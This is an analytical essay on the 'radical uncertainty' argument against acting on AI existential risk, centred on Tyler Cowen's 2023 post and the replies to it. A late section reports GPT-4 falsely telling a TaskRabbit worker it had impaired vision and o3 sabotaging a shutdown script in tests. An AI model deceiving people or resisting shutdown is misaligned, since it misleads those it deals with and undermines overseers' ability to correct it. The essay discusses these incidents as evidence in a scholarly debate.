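# The radical uncertainty argument against acting on AI existential risk

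## The March 2023 exchange and the terms it turns on

The radical uncertainty argument concerns how to respond now to the danger that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. If nobody knows how AI will turn out, that could be a reason to slow its development, a reason to go ahead, or neither. The economist Tyler Cowen gave the argument its best-known form in a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He held that no one can foresee the long-run effects of so large a change and that we should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and Leopold Aschenbrenner answered him within ten days. Alexander accused him of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", which means inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen".

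The question is partly about belief, meaning what a person who knows very little may conclude about how likely a catastrophe is, and partly about action, meaning what that person has reason to do. The four writers often argued about both at once. People can agree on one part and disagree on the other. Two people may both think that nobody can calculate the odds of disaster but disagree about waiting, because one expects a delay to do little harm and the other expects it to let a rival get the technology first. Two others may both want to go ahead even though one thinks the chance of disaster is one in a hundred and the other thinks it is one in ten.

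### Existential risk, AGI and alignment

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur even if people survived, for example if they lived under a permanent tyranny and never regained control of their affairs. The definition excludes terrible disasters that end, such as the Black Death or the Second World War, and most of the harms that newspapers connect with AI, such as propaganda and lost jobs. Mowshowitz complained that people kept confusing those AI harms with existential risk, because the two call for very different remedies.

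AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The boundary is vague, and in March 2023 where to draw it was already a matter of taste. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of its new language model, reported a score around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but said the model was less capable than people in many real-world settings. Alexander thought that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies" as AGI, though most people who used the term meant something stronger. The stakes come from what many copies of such a system could do. Aschenbrenner asked his readers to picture 100 million of the world's smartest researchers, all of them software, helping somebody build a bioweapon.

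Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. OpenAI spent six months on a modest version of this task before releasing GPT-4, using the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the previous model to comply with requests for forbidden content, though users could still find ways around the safeguards. People who write about existential risk worry about the harder problem of keeping control of systems more capable than the people who supervise them. All four writers wanted research on that problem to continue, and Cowen had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

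### The four writers and the order of events

Cowen is an economics professor at George Mason University. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* describes him as director of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre there. He writes the blog Marginal Revolution for a broad public interested in economics and policy, and started it with Alex Tabarrok in August 2003, according to Conversations with Tyler (2023), the podcast he hosts. Alexander, a psychiatrist who publishes under a pen name, writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Many of his readers belong to the rationalist community, a loose movement that tries to reason explicitly in probabilities and has discussed the dangers of AI for years on the web forum LessWrong. Mowshowitz writes for much the same readers on LessWrong and in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. The podcast Clearer Thinking (2023) introduced him as a former professional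 trader and game designer. Aschenbrenner trained in economics and wrote on his blog, For Our Posterity, for readers who like technological progress and distrust calls to stop it.

Cowen already knew Aschenbrenner, and had once told him that he was among the best young economists Cowen had ever met and should probably not go to graduate school. Aschenbrenner tells this story in an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024). The two had also debated AI in person at an Emergent Ventures conference before Aschenbrenner wrote his reply. Cowen called himself a big fan of Alexander in the same paragraph where he accused Alexander of gross misrepresentation.

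OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, described the release as part of an increasingly heated race among technology companies. Microsoft was already building OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Google was adding similar features to its office software. Cowen's post followed on 27 March. By the next day it had reached professional philosophers through Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, in which the editor, Justin Weinberg, accepted the call for humility but still invited readers to speculate.

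The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), 22 March, but the press took it up on 29 March, two days after Cowen's post. The Institute is a campaigning organisation whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. Other AI research could continue. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, listed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, among the first signatories. The Institute's own count later passed 31,000.

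The letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, and they wanted that confidence to rise with the size of the possible effects. Under this rule, developers who don't know what the effects will be must wait. Cowen, writing before the letter was news, had acknowledged the same ignorance but urged his readers to go ahead.

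Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, called the pause a terrible idea that would hold back useful applications in health care and education. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, said the letter added to the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms already occurring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Among the four writers, Cowen opposed the letter, and in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called him the de facto leader of the opposition. Mowshowitz was glad of the letter, mainly as practice in cooperation, though he feared that its standard of proof came close to a ban. Aschenbrenner thought a pause would achieve little then but might be worthwhile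 later.

Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* and Mowshowitz's much longer *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, which goes through Cowen's post passage by passage, were both online by Thursday 30 March. That day *AI risks* (2023), a post on the small personal blog Further or Alternatively, linked to both of them, to a piece by the economics writer Noah Smith broadly on Cowen's side, and to Cowen's answer to Alexander. In that answer, a single dense paragraph in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen complained that Alexander had passed over his main points, that AI was coming whatever anyone argued and that China would not wait, and had failed to consider "the category of Knightian uncertainty". Alexander then replied to Cowen, as he noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*.

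Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023) appeared on 6 April. He wrote it with Cowen's complaints about the two earlier replies in mind, arguing from the history of nuclear weapons and addressing China directly. In early May, The Free Press, an American online magazine, reprinted Cowen's post for a general audience as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). That same week, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and spoke publicly about his fears about AI.

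### Knight, Keynes and "we simply do not know"

The category that Cowen accused Alexander of ignoring goes back to the American economist Frank Knight's book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" only for cases in which people know the odds, either by working them out from the set-up, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. An insurer cannot tell whose house will burn down next year, but it knows from its files roughly how many houses will, and sets its premiums accordingly. Knight's own example was a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and counts the loss as a cost of production.

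Knight reserved "uncertainty" for situations so singular that nobody has a set of similar cases to count. A couple deciding whether to open a kind of café their town has never had can talk to neighbours, study the street and form a hunch, but they have no records from which to calculate the chance that it will last five years. Knight needed the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain why businesses make profits at all. Where everyone knows the odds, a firm can insure against a loss or build it into its prices, and competition removes any surplus. He argued that profit goes to those who bear the uncertainty that no insurer will take on.

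John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in a 1937 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* defending his *General Theory*. He treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. Roulette, he wrote, is not uncertain in his sense, the length of a human life is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His examples of the most uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, and the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. He saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities on such matters: "We simply do not know." A household with a long variable-rate mortgage faces this kind of uncertainty, since it has no way to calculate the odds on interest rates in the loan's twentieth year.

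Keynes then said that because people have to act despite this ignorance, they behave as if they had done the calculation and rely on conventions. They assume that the present is a fair guide to the future, and they copy what most others seem to believe. He was describing investors, and he thought these conventions flimsy enough to collapse without warning. Later probability theorists have disagreed about how far a person may put a number on such ignorance.

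### Three meanings of radical uncertainty

Cowen's own phrase was "radical uncertainty", which he did not define. It can mean at least three things, which place different limits on what a person can say about the future.

Radical uncertainty can mean a wide spread of outcomes. A person can list what might happen and attach probabilities, but there are so many possibilities that no single one is likely. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, for example, each number has a chance of under 3%, so whichever number a player names will probably not come up. The player still knows the odds and can calculate the average result of any bet. Cowen's remark that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" fits this meaning. So does Aschenbrenner's position. He grants "tremendous uncertainty" and puts little weight on any single scenario, but still estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from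 AI at about 5% over twenty years.

Radical uncertainty can also mean that a person can name the possible outcomes but has no defensible way to say how probable each one is. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane under radical uncertainty about its landing safely. There are only two outcomes, and the passenger lacks only their probabilities. Knight's entrepreneur faces this kind of uncertainty, Keynes's example of a European war illustrates it, and Cowen invoked it against Alexander. Somebody in this position can still rank the outcomes from best to worst, but cannot weight them by probability and take an average.

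The phrase can also refer to outcomes that nobody has thought of. Parents in 1985 who worried about their baby's teenage years might have listed drugs, car crashes and bad company. They would not have assigned social media any probability, even a low one, because they had no concept of it. Cowen's historical examples are of this kind. When he writes that no one at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, he is describing people who lacked the concepts for what was coming. They could not have gained those concepts by better estimating the odds of the outcomes they already had in mind.

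Which of these meanings applies depends partly on how someone describes the future. The question "Will there be human beings in 2100?" has two possible answers, both known, so a person can lack the odds but not the outcomes. The question "How will people live in 2100?" has more answers than anyone could list, many of them not yet conceivable, so the same person can also lack outcomes. Cowen's post moves between both kinds of question, and the "radical agnosticism" he recommends draws on more than one of the meanings. An agnostic declines to give odds, but in the same sentence Cowen gives rough ones by calling every specific scenario "pretty unlikely".

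## Cowen's argument in steps

Cowen wrote his Marginal Revolution post as an essay, with jokes and asides, and did not list his premises. His reasoning can be summarized in five steps and two conclusions.

1. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and nobody can foresee what AI will do.
2. So every specific scenario for AI, human extinction included, is a "distant" possibility.
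3. Long argument about the future makes people more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a future that works.
4. The calm in which most living Americans grew up is ending anyway, so carrying on as before is not an option.
5. AI will bring large benefits, help against other dangers and prolong American leadership, and if Americans wait, a rival will build it instead.

Conclusion A: high estimates of existential risk from AI should not move us.

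Conclusion B: we should take the plunge.

Steps 1 to 3 are about what to believe, and they support A. Steps 4 and 5 are about the choice that Americans face, and they support B. A person could reject A entirely and still accept B, but Cowen moves from the first group to the second with the words "Given this radical uncertainty", so a reader can easily think that B depends on A.

### Why high estimates should not move us

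Cowen uses his historical examples to argue that people could not foresee the effects of major technologies, and that adopting those technologies was right on balance. Printing, he says, made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests counting the Wars of Religion among its harms. A printer in Mainz in 1460 could not have foreseen these effects. But Cowen also says that anyone replaying history would take the press "in a heartbeat", and that people were on balance right to go ahead with fire. These judgments about how things turned out give some encouragement to go ahead with AI, which the early printers' ignorance alone does not.

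Cowen also limits his claim about ignorance to the medium and long term. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly.

From this he infers that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like any other future somebody might imagine, and he declines to argue with pessimists on their own terms. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 30% and backs the figure with a chain of nine claims. The usual response would be to look for the weakest claim. Cowen thinks that anyone who starts checking the claims has already conceded too much, namely that such chains can tell us about the distant future at all. (Extinction could come about in many ways, so each scenario could be unlikely without extinction itself being unlikely.)

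In step 3, Cowen explains how thoughtful people could arrive at high estimates without good evidence. It is easy to describe how a family restaurant might fail, because the rent could go up or the cook could leave. It is harder to describe how it would still be thriving in forty years, because that involves dishes, customers and grandchildren who do not exist yet. People discussing its future will therefore list many ways to fail and say little about success, whatever its real prospects. Cowen thinks the same happens when people discuss AI. They can make the case for destruction in one word, "boom", and the longer they talk, the harder it becomes to see how everything could fit together.

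At that point, he says, one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a working society relies on knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no single mind can collect. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has yet made. On either view, if people learn to cope with advanced AI, they will use methods that nobody arguing about it in 2023 could have listed. A pessimist's failure to imagine those methods is therefore only weak evidence that they will never exist.

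This is the best part of the case for A, and one can accept it without finding ignorance reassuring. If long discussion pushes people towards believing in doom whether or not doom is likely, then the belief they reach that way gives others little evidence that it is. A juror who hears only the prosecution will grow surer of the defendant's guilt whether or not the defendant is guilty. Anyone who knows the juror heard only one side should discount the juror's confidence, but should not conclude that the defendant is innocent. Read this way, A removes one reason for alarm but leaves open how worried people should be.

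### Why Cowen would go ahead anyway

Cowen opens the post by saying that nearly all living Americans have known only a world in which the United States was dominant and kept them fairly safe, and in which technology did not change radically. The exceptions are people who remember the Second World War or were drafted for Korea or Vietnam. Everyone else, he says, has lived in a bubble "outside of history", a point he later uses to argue against waiting. He expects AI to bring radical technological change, and he thinks American dominance may end too, depending on what happens in Ukraine and Taiwan.

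When his imagined reader raises the objection about the plane, Cowen answers that the old calm is going to end anyway, probably soon, so people will face radical uncertainty whether or not they go ahead with AI. He does not say that he would board the plane or that it is safer than it looks. The remaining question for Cowen is whether people will "at least get something for our trouble".

This answer depends on more than step 4. A war over Taiwan would end the calm without exposing anyone to an AI that nobody can control. AI is also one of the two things Cowen expects to end the calm, so he needs a reason to think it would arrive even if Americans held back.

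He finds that reason in China. If Americans wait, he says, they will get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of an international agreement under which everybody waits, because that would be harder than reviving the World Trade Organization, making the United Nations work or stopping the war in Ukraine, and governments cannot do any of those. His case for going ahead also includes the benefits of making intelligence more freely available, help with other existential risks, and a longer period of American leadership, since American companies were ahead in 2023.

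Cowen also asks what kind of civilisation turns away from the challenge of more intelligence, and whether a society with so little confidence might perish with or without AI. He says that Americans "designed/tolerated" a decentralised society so that they could take plunges like this one, and that they have already taken it.

A reader can reject A and still accept B, because A concerns how seriously to take an estimate of the risk if American companies press on, while B depends on how much waiting would change that risk. Suppose the reader puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% if the Americans press on, and also at 10% if they wait and Chinese companies build the same systems a few years later. Waiting would then make nobody safer, and it would forgo whatever good the Americans would have done with the technology in the meantime. This reader should accept B despite being very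 worried. If waiting would instead bring the chance down to 6%, the reader would have to weigh a reduction of four percentage points against the lost benefits and the lost lead.

A does not imply B either. Someone who dismisses every estimate of extinction risk may still want to slow AI down because of its possible effects on jobs or elections.

Cowen has to reconcile step 5 with step 1. If nobody can foresee the medium-term results of a radical technology, it is hard to see how he can know that this one will bring immense benefits and prolong American leadership. His best defence is the exception he makes for the short term. He could observe in 2023 that American companies led and that China showed no sign of stopping, and he needs to forecast only a few years ahead to say that cheap tutoring or faster programming will be useful. His claim that AI can help with other existential risks concerns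 a more distant future, so the exception supports it less. The argument for B is therefore strongest when it relies on near-term facts about competition and near-term benefits, and treats the long run as equally unpredictable whichever country develops the technology first.

### What Cowen does not claim

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reprinted passages of the post and inserted "Therefore, it'll be fine" between them, but Cowen never writes that AI will be fine. He calls extinction a distant possibility, and he expects AI to panic many people, disorient the rest and overturn fortunes.

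Cowen comes closest to Alexander's sentence when he gives his view that the good from radical technological change "will considerably outweigh the bad". This is an awkward forecast to make just before recommending agnosticism, but he makes it before discussing the limits of prediction and does not derive it from them. A reader can fairly object that his only support for it is that earlier technologies turned out well.

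Cowen supports constructive work on alignment for the same reason that he supports work to improve any other technology. People can do this work without accepting a high estimate of the risk, and he does not think that agnostics should do nothing about safety.

### Cowen's other versions of the argument

Cowen had argued for something close to B three months before GPT-4 appeared. On 15 December 2022 he gave an online talk at the University of St Andrews about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. According to the announcement, CEPPA's *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022), the talk would discuss how important existential risk is compared with economic growth.

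In the talk he questioned the stakes as well as the odds. Some effective altruists give great weight to extinction because it would cancel a future in which trillions of people might live across the galaxy. Cowen doubted that anybody could calculate the value of a world so unlike our own. He also doubted that humanity would get that far, since even a tiny yearly chance of a major nuclear war accumulates. A chance of 0.1% a year comes to about 63% over a thousand years. To him, letting the galactic future guide present decisions began to look like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should settle how one lives. This gives A a second support, since a high estimate of the risk might fail to move somebody who doubts either the probability or the size of the loss. But doubts about the far future don't apply to the deaths of the eight billion people already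 alive, which would be a catastrophe on any view of that future.

Cowen was more direct about China in the talk than in the post. He said that if he could stop all AI progress everywhere with a magic wand, he could see the case for doing it, though he did not want to debate it. Since nobody can do that, he saw a choice between the United States coming first with China second and the reverse, and he wanted the United States to win. So he could argue for B without A, supporting going "full steam ahead" while leaving open whether AI was too dangerous to build.

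Cowen was also pessimistic about alignment. Even if researchers aligned 97% of AI systems, he argued, the remaining 3% could reproduce and take over. This is a reason not to count on a safety programme to justify a delay, but it is also a reason to be more afraid. It fits poorly with step 2, because it describes a specific route to disaster and treats it as hard to block.

In an early 2023 interview, excerpted by Book Haven, Cowen gave a different reason for doubting that AI would rise up and destroy the world. He saw no evidence for it because the systems of the time predicted text, did not think and could not interact with the physical world in the way the scenario required. This argument relied on knowing what the technology was, whereas his March argument would rely on nobody knowing what it would become. Engineers could therefore defeat the earlier argument by building a system that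 acts in the world, but no system they built would defeat the March one.

In May 2023, Cowen shifted his emphasis to the burden of proof. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) shared a summary of his conversation with the host of EconTalk, an economics podcast. He had argued that people who fear destruction need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. He also challenged them to produce a mathematical model of the danger. His earlier post contains no such challenge, and if arguing at length only feeds an illusion of predictability, a detailed model should persuade him no more than a long argument. The May version gives his opponents a way to win the argument. It also adds an objection unrelated to China, that governments would need new powers to enforce a slowdown.

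By 2026 Cowen was asking people worried about AI risk for predictions that an investor could use. The idea is that people who really expect disaster should bet on it, for instance by selling shares short, which makes money when prices fall. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, had paid off well. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful can consistently expect the companies behind it to prosper first, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on extinction.

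In a February 2026 interview, The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), Cowen gave another reason to favour American leadership in AI. He said that the smartest AI systems have a Western outlook, roughly centre-left, and called this arguably "the biggest soft power win in all of human history", soft power being influence through attraction instead of force. In the post, leadership had mattered mainly because of who would hold a powerful technology, but here it matters because people all over the world will consult systems that reflect the values of the country that made them. This benefit shrinks if alignment fails, because it depends on developers being able to shape their most capable systems. His Free Press column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, published that March, repeated his earlier point that a government may be tempted to slow AI development but its enemies will not.

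### Cochrane, Smith and the limits of steering

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, used the argument from ignorance against regulators in a 2024 essay for a collection on AI and democracy. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* summarises his thesis as the claim that regulation of AI threatens democracy and AI itself does not. Like Cowen, he starts with Gutenberg. In a passage quoted in Managerial Econ's *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024), he describes Luther's pamphlets as the misinformation of their day, which the Catholic Church tried to censor. The Reformation led to a century of terrible wars, but nobody at the time foresaw them, and the censors were worried about other things.

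Cochrane extends Cowen's printing press example to officials. He argues that they, like the pessimists Cowen criticized, cannot know what AI will do, and that any rules they write in advance will probably target the wrong danger. In his conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he responds to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had written that disrupting complex social relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences and that society should therefore pay more attention to where innovation is going. Cochrane accepts the premise but argues that if nobody can foresee the consequences, the political and regulatory system cannot do anything about them. He thinks competition, the courts, the press and universities should find and fix problems as they occur. Sooran, in *Cochrane's Law*, summarizes the advice as waiting to regulate until people have experience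 of what AI does and of its downsides.

This supports B in a way that Cowen's post does not, because it would apply even if China did not exist. But it works only for harms that leave somebody able to learn from them. Cochrane's favourite comparison is aviation, where early aircraft were dangerous and engineers made them safer over the years. They could do so because investigators were alive to study the wreckage, whereas nobody would be left to study an extinction. Cochrane was mostly writing about jobs, censorship and democracy, where the advice to learn by experience is much easier to defend.

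Cochrane also ends the essay with "Relax. It's going to be great", shortly after granting that AI's effects will be complex and unforeseen. He seems to move from uncertainty to optimism more openly than Cowen does.

The dispute revived on 13 July 2026, when economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a short statement through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now* (2026). *We Must Act Now* warns of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI toward complementing human workers. Cochrane objected on X that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", in a post quoted by Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

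Cochrane expanded on this in a Cato Institute podcast. He said that regulators did not tell Orville Wright how to set the flaps on his aeroplane. When the host mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and military misuse, Cochrane replied that he ranked the "unknown unknowns" higher, but he still wanted to wait and see, since people can respond to problems once they appear. He thought the harm from acting on vague fears was easier to see in the historical record. China gave up its great treasure ships in the 1400s because its rulers thought them socially unsettling, and Western countries held back nuclear power for a generation. Cowen's examples were all technologies that people went ahead with. Cochrane adds some that people stopped and describes the harm from stopping each one, but he does not say how many technologies people were right to stop.

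Cowen himself had signed the statement, as the podcast's host pointed out. It is about jobs and living standards and does not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down, so a person can sign it and hold both A and B. But by signing it, Cowen did disagree with Cochrane about what ignorance implies for government, since Cochrane thinks nobody can steer a technology they do not understand.

Smith refused to sign for the more specific reason that experts who tried to steer AI towards helping workers would be guessing, and would hand out rewards and penalties more or less at random. He wrote that James Watt in 1765 could not have predicted most of the uses of steam power, and so could not have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. DeLong (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, reposted the essay and shared the suspicion of a call to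 action that doesn't specify any action, though he was not sure he would have refused to sign.

Smith argued that doing nothing might be the best economic policy, but in the same essay he made an exception for security, calling AI "a very severe security threat" and saying that people must act on it. The exception is reasonable because security policy needs less foresight here than economic policy. To steer AI towards creating jobs, an official would have to predict how thousands of businesses will use it, while making it harder for someone to build a bioweapon with AI requires knowing that such an attack is possible and which safeguards would hinder it.

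## The charge that uncertainty is being treated as safety

Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten by naming a fallacy and then looking for a better argument in Cowen's post. As he defines it, the fallacy starts from the premise that a situation is completely uncertain ("We have literally no idea how it could go") and concludes, "Therefore, it'll be fine." He says the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise.

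Alexander writes that people had already reasoned this way for years about when AGI would arrive. But AI moved faster after 2017 than most of them expected, and he concluded that when people have no idea when something will happen, the answer is sometimes "soon". Aschenbrenner gives an example involving Cowen. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was arguing that AGI might be near. Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt and, in Aschenbrenner's paraphrase, that nobody could predict such a thing. Aschenbrenner considers this a forgivable mistake, but it made him more sceptical when Cowen called the risk unpredictable too. The example is not a clear case of the fallacy, since Aschenbrenner does not report that Cowen concluded AGI was far away. It does show that someone can say nobody can predict a thing when a few people are predicting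 it fairly well.

Alexander tests the inference by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody knows who built it or what they want, yet few people would conclude that it is harmless. So complete ignorance is not reassuring in itself. If people find it reassuring about AI, they must be relying on something else, such as their good experience with earlier inventions.

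The starship differs from AI in ways that matter to Cowen. Nobody on Earth is building it or expects to profit from it, and no rival country will launch it if Americans don't. The example is therefore relevant to how likely a catastrophe is, but not much to whether to go ahead with a technology.

People used uncertainty as an argument against acting on climate change long before they used it about AI. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised American Republicans to keep stressing that scientists were not certain about global warming. But if scientists cannot tell whether a doubling of carbon dioxide will warm the planet by 1.5 degrees or by 4.5, then 4.5 degrees is possible. *Scientific Uncertainty and Climate Change* (Lewandowsky et al., 2014) showed that greater uncertainty raises the expected damage if each extra degree does more harm than the one before. Suppose damage grows with the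 square of the warming. A certain warming of 3 degrees then does 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 1.5 or 4.5 degrees does 11.25 units on average. The climate and AI arguments share only the faulty inference from uncertainty to inaction, because climate scientists can use measurements and physical theory to limit the range of outcomes, and nobody has anything comparable for AI.

### Alexander's search for a better argument

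Alexander says he would normally restate an opponent's case in its strongest form, but he had trouble finding a strong form of this one and tries three versions.

Cowen might mean that hardly anything threatens to kill off humanity, so anyone who expects AI to do it needs strong evidence, which radical uncertainty rules out. Alexander replies that nobody has a record of alien starships, or of AIs more capable than people, from which to estimate how often they threaten humanity. People can choose past cases that make the danger look negligible or nearly certain, and he thinks Cowen has given no argument for one choice over another.

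Cowen might instead mean that the future could go in a hundred ways and that extinction is only one of them, which would give it a 1% chance. Alexander sees a hint of this in Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant. He applies the same reasoning to the starship by listing aliens who want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle on Venus. He says he could get the chance that the ship kills everyone below 0.5% by inventing more such stories. But the danger cannot depend on how many stories someone can invent.

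Finally, Alexander suggests that Cowen treats whatever nobody has proved as having zero probability. He compares this to the early weeks of COVID-19. In his telling, when someone worried that the new coronavirus could spread from person to person, doctors found that nobody had studied the question and announced that there was "no evidence" of such spread. When asked for evidence that the virus could *not* spread this way, they replied that they needed none because that was the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until somebody disproves it. They then opposed quarantines, and the virus spread.

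This is a caricature, but it has a basis in fact. On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization said on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. One of its officials said the same day that limited transmission was possible, and six days later a leading Chinese expert confirmed that it was happening. So investigators had done some work, and the official wording was more careful than Alexander's version. The mistake he describes was to treat the lack of clear evidence of spread as evidence that the virus was not spreading.

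### When missing evidence counts as evidence

Logicians call this mistake the argument from ignorance. Irving Copi's textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1953) describes it as concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. Copi makes an exception when competent people have looked for something and would probably have found it if it existed. Their failure to find it is then good evidence that it doesn't exist. For example, a traveller who sees no 6.15 train in a complete timetable can safely conclude that there isn't one.

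Probability theory explains the exception. Suppose a doctor initially thinks a new virus is as likely as not to spread between people. If nobody has investigated, she will find no studies whether it spreads or not, so her estimate should stay at 50%. Now suppose a team has followed patients' families closely enough to detect a contagious virus nine times out of ten, and it detects no spread. Out of 200 such viruses, 100 would be contagious and the team would miss 10 of them, while the other 100 would all give a clean result. Only 10 of the 110 clean results would come from contagious viruses, so her estimate should fall to about 9%. The more likely a search is to find a danger that exists, the more a failure to find it should lower the estimate.

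Further or Alternatively made an argument of this better kind about AI in March 2023. It distinguished things that are dangerous when left to themselves, such as hippos and smallpox, from things that are dangerous only when people misuse them, such as knives and grand pianos, and saw no reason to put AI in the first group. It pointed out that computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and essays, yet none had ever objected to being switched off. It added that Microsoft had stopped its unruly Bing chatbot more easily than anyone can stop a seagull from taking a sandwich. If cleverness alone produced dangerous desires, it argued, people should have seen at least a little trouble by then.

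This argument is better than the doctors' reasoning because it specifies what people would have observed if the danger were real. But it still assumes that trouble would increase gradually with ability. A chatbot that cannot carry out a plan longer than a conversation cannot resist a shutdown, so people would have seen little resistance in 2023 whether or not later systems were going to resist.

There was also some evidence of AI systems behaving in worrying ways. In a test before its release, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it was a person with impaired vision. Readers brought up the incident in a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten (2023). Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in some of its experiments. These behaviours in staged tests were far from catastrophic, but the blogger's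 argument depended on nobody having seen anything like them.

In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen came close to arguing from missing evidence. He had asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is high, and he took its answer to mean that no such paper existed. He had never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz point to one either. He wrote that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He asked young people interested in the subject what they would infer from the lack of such a paper.

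Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, answered in the comments. He agreed that alignment researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show that an AI might pursue power against its developers' intentions, and that this hypothesis was credible enough to investigate, whether people put its probability at 10% or 90%.

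The missing paper is a reasonable ground for distrusting precise and very high estimates, because people who hold them should be able to explain where the numbers come from. But it is weak evidence that the danger is small, because researchers in a young field who published mostly on web forums would probably have lacked such a paper whether they were right or wrong. Cowen conceded that none of this showed the claims of extreme risk to be wrong, so he did not treat an unproven risk as zero.

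Other writers have come closer to treating uncertainty as safety. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that people "dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores" and attend to harms they can already observe. But dismissing a shaky forecast of disaster gives no grounds for predicting safety. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes press coverage that similarly dismisses extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" (Price 2023). The description is true, but it applies to every way humanity might end. Nobody could have observed an earlier human extinction, so the lack of a precedent doesn't show whether the danger is large or small.

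People who fear AI can make the same error by inferring danger from the lack of proof of safety. In the comment thread that mentioned the TaskRabbit incident, one reader complained of "null hypothesis football", in which each side declares its own view the default and demands that the other side disprove it. Another pointed out that nobody could disprove that a fleet of Vogon warships, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, was on its way to demolish the Earth and that advanced AI was the only hope of stopping it. If a lack of disproof justified alarm, it would justify rushing to build AI as well as stopping its development.

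A burden of proof can still be a sensible rule for decisions. Criminal courts acquit unless the prosecution proves its case, because most people think it worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty. Drug regulators put the burden on the manufacturer, because they fear a harmful medicine more than a delay. Neither rule determines how likely guilt or harm is. Cowen in effect proposed a similar rule when he asked the worriers for a more convincing case. His complaint that they would give up too much freedom is a relevant reason for it, though he would also have to weigh the harm of ignoring a real danger.

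### How far the charge is fair

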